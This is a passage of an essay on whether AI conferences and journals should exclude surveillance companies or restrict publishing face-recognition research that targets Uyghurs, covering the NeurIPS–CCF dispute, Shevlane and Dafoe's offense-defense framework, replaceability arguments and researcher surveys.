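The CCF does not seem to have carried out its threat to delist NeurIPS. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that copies the CCF's list, still ranks NeurIPS in the top category. This is weak evidence, since whoever maintains the page may not have updated it after March. But the CCF had made delisting conditional on NeurIPS not correcting its mistake, so the apology made it easy for the CCF to drop the threat.

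Some researchers in China remained nervous. In April, The Wire China quoted one who called whether to submit "a rather difficult decision." Another, a former area chair, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

No public figures show how many stayed away. NeurIPS has not published a total for main-track submissions in 2026 or a breakdown by country, but other counts rose. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase. Submissions to the separate track for position papers, which argue for a view, rose from nearly 700 (NeurIPS, 2025) to about 970. The second figure is an estimate based on the 178 submissions that NeurIPS (2026) rejected for suspected AI writing, which it said were 18.4 percent of the total. AI may have written some of the additional papers.

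Even a main-track total might not reveal a boycott. If mainland institutions normally supply 15 percent of submissions and half of their researchers stayed away, the total would fall by 7.5 percent. But submissions grew by about 32 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, so the conference could lose those papers and still grow.

Chinese participation continued. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Tie-Yan Liu of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing is giving the opening invited talk in Sydney, and is the first scholar at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give one at the main venue, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！* (2026).

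IJCAI, a large general AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The CCF downgraded it from its A category to B, yet IJCAI 2026 received more than 4,000 papers from China, over 60 percent of the total. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concludes that people may overestimate the influence of CCF ratings. That follows only if authors knew about the downgrade before they submitted, which is unclear. The two cases also differ because a lower rating only makes a paper count for less, whereas a paper at a boycotted conference might look disloyal.

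### What the rule did and did not test

NeurIPS withdrew the broad rule on March 27, before the May 4 abstract deadline, so the rule never stopped a paper. The episode therefore gives no direct evidence of how exclusion would affect a surveillance company, but it is evidence of how strongly Chinese organisations would react.

Even that evidence is imperfect, because the broad rule covered far more than surveillance companies. It would have excluded Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and WIRED also counted Tencent among those affected. A rule against only the few companies known to have offered Uyghur recognition would have affected fewer people, and some Western researchers who objected in March might have supported it. The CCF probably would not have, since it demanded equal rights for all institutions.

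The narrow rule has an odd result for ethnic targeting. Officers in Xinjiang's police bureau, which was on the SDN list, could not submit a paper on any subject, but a company that sells the police their cameras can submit one on face recognition. The Construction Corps also runs universities, and a botanist or a doctor at one of them might count as "affiliated with an SDN", though no such case is public.

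### Where excluded companies could go

A company that NeurIPS turned away could post the same paper on a preprint server that day or submit it to a conference in China. It could also keep reading everyone else's papers, which are free online. The rule would block only the company's own publications at one conference, and hardly any police surveillance relies on those; Megvii, for example, did not need a NeurIPS paper to build its alert.

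Some authors could also avoid the rule by listing another affiliation. NeurIPS requires authors to keep a profile of their current affiliations, including part-time consulting, and may reject a paper if a profile is out of date. That would catch careless authors, but a company scientist with a university post could leave the company out. Joint laboratories, such as the one SenseTime had with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, would be harder to judge, because excluding them would stop their students from publishing at NeurIPS, while admitting them would let the company still take part through the laboratory.

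Exclusion could make these companies harder to monitor. Harvey traced the corporate users of the withdrawn datasets through their published papers. If those companies published less, or only in places outsiders rarely read, investigators would have less evidence.

Broad exclusion could also speed up a split between American and Chinese research that began years earlier. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that cooperation between the two countries on AI peaked in 2019. Zhang describes two clusters forming, one around each country. Visa restrictions and US investigations of Chinese scientists had already discouraged joint work, so a link that was online for four days can't be a major cause of the split.

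But the dispute gave Chinese institutions a reason to invest in alternatives. According to The Wire China, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences within weeks to discuss making the conferences more competitive. "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others", wrote Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee. Chinese researchers publish enough to support a large conference of their own. The New York-based Association for Computing Machinery published 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40 percent had a corresponding author in China, twice the share in 2020.

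Such a split would probably make things slightly worse for the people under surveillance. China's main biometrics conference has already accepted a paper on distinguishing Uyghurs from Han, and reviewers in China take a personal risk if they object to what the police do. NeurIPS reviewers miss most ethical problems, but they can at least raise this one openly. A split would also reduce contact between the engineers who build these systems and colleagues abroad who might criticise them, though nobody has measured whether that contact changes what engineers are willing to build.

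### Should a conference exclude surveillance companies?

Nobody has a right to a place at NeurIPS, which rejects about three quarters of main-track papers. Acceptance gives a company prestige and helps it recruit. A Reuters report in The Standard describes the conference as a place where companies hire the best people in the field. Organisers could reasonably refuse those benefits to a company that builds software to pick out a persecuted minority, even if doing so doesn't stop the software. Refusal might also lead some engineers to choose another employer, although there is no evidence of how many would.

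A rule about employers also has practical advantages. It is based on what a company has already done, so nobody has to guess how readers will use a paper. Hikvision's signed contract for software that recognises Uyghurs is better evidence than most ethics reviewers see. Organisers can also apply the rule far more consistently than ethics review, where two NeurIPS committees flagged almost entirely different papers.

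The main objection to the rule is that it punishes people for where they work. A SenseTime engineer with a paper on reading X-rays may have had nothing to do with the police and may not be able to change jobs easily. Tan Zhi Xuan objected that the March policy "unfairly harms researchers based on arbitrary determinations by the U.S. government".

The rule would also miss much of the research that caused the disputes over publication. Researchers employed by universities wrote the Dalian study and the first of the criminality papers. A rule based on employers would have allowed both, but it would have blocked a surveillance company's paper on image compression.

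Using the US government's lists makes this worse. The lists follow American foreign policy, so the government can add or remove a company for reasons unrelated to Uyghurs, such as a trade deal. The Entity List also names foreign organisations, so it would not cover a domestic supplier of police face recognition such as Clearview AI. A conference that wanted to exclude companies for ethnic targeting would need its own criteria, such as a signed contract or a documented product, and would have to apply them in every country and hear appeals. NeurIPS relies on volunteers to review papers and has nobody whose job is to investigate companies.

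A milder option is for conferences to accept a company's papers but refuse its sponsorship, exhibition stand and recruiting events. This would take away much of the publicity without punishing individual authors, and organisers would have less to investigate because far fewer companies sponsor a conference than submit papers to it. The organisers of the face recognition contest at Imperial College London did something similar when they removed DeepGlint as a sponsor.

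## Arguments for and against restricting publication

The disputes over faces, DNA, datasets and conference rules involve much the same arguments. Supporters of restrictions say that publication makes ethnic targeting cheaper and more respectable, and that some research isn't worth the risk. Supporters of openness say that outsiders can't find flaws in research they haven't seen, and that a government can do the work in secret anyway.

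### Cost and respectability

A company that wants to classify faces by ethnicity may have to try several methods before it finds one that works, and a published paper saves it some of that expense. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that the benefit depends on who reads the research and what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps highly skilled groups that could almost have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts could recreate it from the paper. A pretrained model helps those who can't afford to train their own.

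One reply is that a paper saves only a small part of the effort. A company building a Uyghur alarm would still need the labelled faces and the hours of work that Healy described, which a description of a method doesn't supply. This reply is much weaker for a labelled dataset or a trained classifier, because those supply the part that takes the most effort.

One argument for restricting publication is that it can make ethnic targeting seem legitimate. Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at MIT, said AI researchers overlook how often science has served to "legitimize violence against marginalized people", according to ID Tech Wire. A police supplier could cite a journal article as proof that sorting people by ethnicity is ordinary science, and students could come to see it as an ordinary thesis topic.

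Publishing research that enables ethnic targeting probably does more to make such work respectable among researchers than among police. China's police ministry drafted a requirement for Uyghur recognition in 2017, and nothing suggests that it needed a journal's approval. But the argument that publication makes such work respectable applies even when the method is already online because, unlike the argument about cost, it doesn't depend on secrecy.

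### Research with too little benefit

Yves Moreau asks whether anyone needs models that track Tibetans and Uyghurs, which implies that some tasks aren't worth doing. A 2020 *Nature* editorial, *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*, describes other scientists who think researchers should not do certain types of study. On this view, if a study has no benefit, even a small chance of harm is enough reason not to publish it, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting how police will behave.

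Opponents of restriction usually reply that benefits are hard to foresee. The Dalian researchers suggested that their results might help anthropologists, and a broad ban on studying minorities could exclude those groups from useful research. But an anthropologist studying how faces vary needs measurements, not a program that assigns a stranger to one of three ethnic groups. The argument for restriction seems right for programs whose only output is whether someone belongs to a persecuted group. But it covers few papers and does not extend to datasets such as FairFace, which testers can use to find bias.

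### Whether openness helps the defence

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, because people might use it to produce fake news and reviews. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised the decision. When his team released a similar model in full, he argued that researchers needed such tools to "expose and guard against potentially malicious use cases". Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

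These arguments come from computer security, where publishing a flaw tends to help defenders because the program's maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to users. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, doubt that the same is true of AI. They point to a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

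Their framework weighs the help a publication gives attackers against the help it gives defenders. In simplified form:

**Change in misuse = extra harm attackers can do − extra harm defenders can prevent**

How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another. If they wouldn't, it depends on whether they could understand the publication and use it, or would need much else. Publication matters most to groups skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

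The same two steps apply to defenders, who may already know about the danger. The benefit of publication to them also depends on how many more people would then work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to deliver to everyone at risk. The answers for a method of recognising Uyghurs are very different from those for a software flaw.

| Question | Flaw in a program | Method for recognising Uyghur faces |
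| --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Probably, for Chinese police and their large suppliers; less likely for others |
| Could attackers use it? | Sometimes with very little skill | Only with engineers and labelled faces |
| Would defenders know of the danger anyway? | Not always, because flaws can stay hidden | Yes, at least since the press reports of 2019 |
| Does a defence exist? | Usually a repair | Hardly any for the people targeted |
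| Can it reach everyone at risk? | Often automatically | Only through laws, courts or suppliers who refuse |

### Testing the result

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in "a significant fraction of cases". Ethnicity classification looks like one of them, because the people targeted have few defences. They can't replace their faces, and covering up at a checkpoint may attract attention. They also can't tell when a camera has classified them. If publication helps attackers at all, there is little defensive benefit to offset that help.

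Restricting publication may not prevent ethnic targeting. David Scalzo, an early investor in the face recognition company Clearview AI, argued that laws have to determine what is legal "but you can't ban technology" (quoted in Turk's 2020 talk at a face analysis conference, *Is FG Enabling a Surveillance Dystopia?*). A government with its own engineers and ethnic records could develop an ethnicity classifier in secret. If it already has one, a new paper does neither harm nor good there.

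Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Suppose a paper raises a small supplier's chance of building a working classifier from 20 to 50 percent, and a national police force's chance from 95 to 96 percent. The supplier's chance rises by 30 times as much. But if the police force watches 100 times as many people, the paper would still be expected to expose more than three times as many people to the software through the police as through the supplier (1 × 100 against 30 × 1). So the argument about secret state work succeeds only if the gain to the state is almost zero. A gain that small is plausible in Xinjiang, but less so for a police force without ethnic records.

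Another challenge is that journalists, legislators and export-control officials can also defend the people targeted, and they mostly need to know who is building a system, not how it works. Published papers can reveal this, as Adam Harvey's work on face datasets showed. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves value openness for making laboratories accountable. A paper by a surveillance company's engineers could therefore help defenders more than attackers if its method is routine and its author list shows who is building the system. But a public notice naming the authors, funder, data and purpose would keep most of that benefit without releasing the method.

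A critic could also object that the Dalian study's program was too inaccurate to help anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe advise against judging a single paper by its current weaknesses. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon became easier to steer. Similarly, a classifier that is right 78 percent of the time could be the starting point for a better one.

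The result therefore holds for methods whose main use is to identify members of a persecuted group, although the harm from any one paper may be small. Other research on ethnicity and faces can fall outside it. For example, testing face recognition for bias may prevent wrongful stops, but these are unintended harms and the framework mainly covers deliberate ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the ordinary benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a result against publication is only one consideration for an editor.

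### "Someone else will do it" as a prediction

The claim that someone else will do the work can mean either that the police will develop the method themselves or that another researcher will publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe take the first possibility into account but exclude the second. They think researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose four laboratories could each write the same paper. Each reasons correctly that the other three will publish, so its own restraint would change nothing, and all four publish. If all four had held back, the method would have stayed unpublished. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the puzzle behind such cases. If acts are wrong only because of their results, there seem to be no grounds for condemning any one of these papers, even though the four together do harm.

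Asking about the whole field makes sense for a body that can set rules for much of it, but is less helpful to one that can't. NeurIPS, for example, has no power over a biometrics conference in China. A researcher deciding alone also has to consider what others will do, which is rarely certain. If three other laboratories each have an independent 50 percent chance of publishing a method, one laboratory's restraint has a 12.5 percent chance of keeping it unpublished, which may be worth the loss of a paper.

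The chance that someone else would do the same research also depends on what the research is. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea that if a person didn't take a job, others would do much of the work anyway. In 2015 it published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which gave the example of a journalist who covers neglected subjects and writes stories that otherwise wouldn't exist. Hundreds of groups could make a small improvement in face detection, but few researchers could recruit 100 Uyghur students for a collection of photographs.

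Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes computer vision students who worried about military and surveillance uses of their field. From the advice they got, the students thought established researchers saw such tools as inevitable and ethical responsibility as mostly a matter of making incremental improvements. A student who accepts this view has little reason to refuse a project, and each project that isn't refused makes the next one harder to refuse.

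The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a similar effect, the "spiral". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains it with the example of voting for a party that always loses. One vote won't win the election, but it may help stop the party's support from collapsing. Likewise, a laboratory that turns down work on ethnicity classification could make it easier for others to refuse, although nobody seems to have measured this.

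### "Someone else will do it" as an excuse

Even if a person correctly predicts that someone else will do the work, the prediction may not excuse them for doing it. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an earlier essay, describes a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better not to develop these weapons, but says, correctly, that another scientist will do the work otherwise.

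MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, gives some support to this kind of reasoning. He argues that making a difference should be one important consideration in every moral theory, and that a morally controversial but well-paid career can be justified if the person donates much of the income, partly because someone else would otherwise take the job. He doesn't extend this to "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

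A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog disputes that exception. If doing less harm or more good than one's replacement is enough to justify taking a job, the post argues, "no job is off limits". MacAskill thought a morally sensitive person would be unlikely to manage a reprehensible career, but the post cites Hannah Arendt's view that people who do evil are usually ordinary.

The excuse that someone else would publish the work anyway fails for most papers on ethnic targeting, even by the standard the post criticises, because a researcher who publishes a Uyghur classifier does no less harm than a rival who would have published the same one. The researcher could do less harm by withholding the trained model or working only on ways to expose such systems, but that would be a reason to change the project rather than continue it.

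People can also share responsibility for a wrong they could not have prevented. Matthew Turk, who quoted Scalzo in his talk, told fellow researchers that "We just do research" was no excuse for ignoring social and policy questions. Turk helped develop eigenfaces, an early face recognition method. In the talk, he described how a company used a system based on eigenfaces at the 2001 Super Bowl in Florida without telling the public. The system flagged 19 of about 70,000 people entering the stadium as possibly subject to warrants, and nobody was arrested.

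Turk wants researchers to understand the likely effects of their work and tell others about them, which is much less than asking them not to publish. Barabas is stricter, and said that someone who designs a face recognition program for medicine without considering how police could use it is "being negligent". If failing to foresee a possible police use makes a researcher complicit, much of computer vision is implicated, since Kalluri and colleagues expect work in the field to be used for surveillance whether or not its creators mention it. That standard is too broad for an editor to use in choosing which papers to refuse.

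It makes more sense to treat complicity as a matter of degree. A scientist who works with a police college to photograph Uyghurs contributes more directly to ethnic targeting than one who improves object detection, and knows more about the likely use. An editor can decline to take part in the first scientist's project by rejecting the paper, even if another journal will publish it. But this reason for refusing is about the editor's own conduct, so it would apply even if the refusal protected nobody.

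### Prediction, academic freedom and unequal treatment

Rules about dangerous research require someone to predict how others will use a paper. The organisers of ICCV, a computer vision conference, acknowledged in their ethics guidelines that this is difficult because most papers present general methods, and problems arise when the methods are applied. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of misuse in language technology, reports the argument that regulators should therefore forbid the misuse of research rather than whole lines of research.

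Punishing misuse by law, instead of restricting publication, is sensible where the people misusing the research fear the law. It offers little to Uyghurs, because the Chinese authorities both make the law and run the surveillance. Reviewers may be unable to predict how an object detector will be used, but they do not need to make a difficult prediction when a program labels people "Uyghur" or "Han".

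Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange", according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. If one journal refuses a paper, its authors can still publish elsewhere. But if all the large publishers refused a subject, few academics could build a career on it, and a government could press publishers to refuse other subjects it disliked. Scholars who study police abuse could be among the first affected.

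Academic freedom is a better defence of asking a question than of releasing a working tool. A journal could publish research on how police sort people by ethnicity while refusing to publish a classifier that does the sorting. Academic freedom already has limits, including the requirement that research participants consent. The argument from academic freedom is especially weak for studies done with the police in Xinjiang, where neither the participants nor the researchers' colleagues can safely object.

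Restrictions may also fall mainly on authors from some countries. Nature reported that the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had counted at least 84 AI ethics initiatives that had produced high-level principles. Most converged on principles such as fairness and autonomy, but Mittelstadt noted that cultures disagree fundamentally about what those mean in practice. Editors in Europe and North America could easily treat a Chinese police project as repression and a similar one in London as crime prevention.

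A boycott of Chinese research would make this worse. A rule based on the task would be fairer, since it would apply equally to a classifier for Uyghurs and one for a minority in Europe. Editors would still refuse more papers from China as long as most such papers came from there, but that wouldn't make the rule unfair if they applied the same standard to everyone.

### What researchers think

In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers around the world who worked on face recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update and ID Tech Wire reported the main results:

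| View | Share who held it |
| --- | --- |
| Biometric research on vulnerable groups is or may be unethical | 71 percent |
| Such research is acceptable with consent | About 25 percent |
| Researchers need specific informed consent to use people's images | 40 percent (193 of 480) |
| Researchers may use any photo they find online | Nearly 20 percent |
| Research on traits such as ethnicity requires informed consent | Over 40 percent |
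| Nobody should do research on such traits | About 15 percent |

Most respondents were uneasy about studying vulnerable groups, but few wanted to end research on sensitive traits. Many preferred to rely on consent. Slightly more than half thought peer review covering the ethics of research on people was a good way to prevent ethical breaches, and over 40 percent supported more diligence and retractions by journals. Just under half thought face recognition research should require approval from an ethics board, but far fewer were confident that the boards could review it properly.

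Two thirds of the respondents came from Europe and North America, which leaves about 160 for the rest of the world, including China. For a random sample of 480, the margin of error on the 71 percent figure would be about four percentage points. But researchers who cared about ethics were probably more likely to answer, which could skew the figure by more than that. The results are also six years old, from when the Uyghur cases and the withdrawn datasets were recent news.

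No later survey seems to have repeated the questions about vulnerable groups. The closest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Two thirds thought that the creators of an AI system should answer for the effects it has once people use it. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would make it harder for their creators to control those effects.

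This sample was much larger but not clearly more representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, which seems to include everyone who started the survey. Only about 4 percent of those invited gave usable answers. The survey was in English, and 8 percent of respondents who named a country worked in China.

The newer surveys also asked about consent, but for company training data in general rather than for faces. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found that 64 percent of 76 AI practitioners and 90 percent of 212 members of the public opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. They recruited people mainly through mailing lists and social media, so the gap may partly reflect who chose to answer. In O'Donovan and colleagues' data, 47 percent of academic researchers wanted companies to get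 explicit permission for text and images, compared with 37 percent of the British public in an earlier poll. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of the researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.
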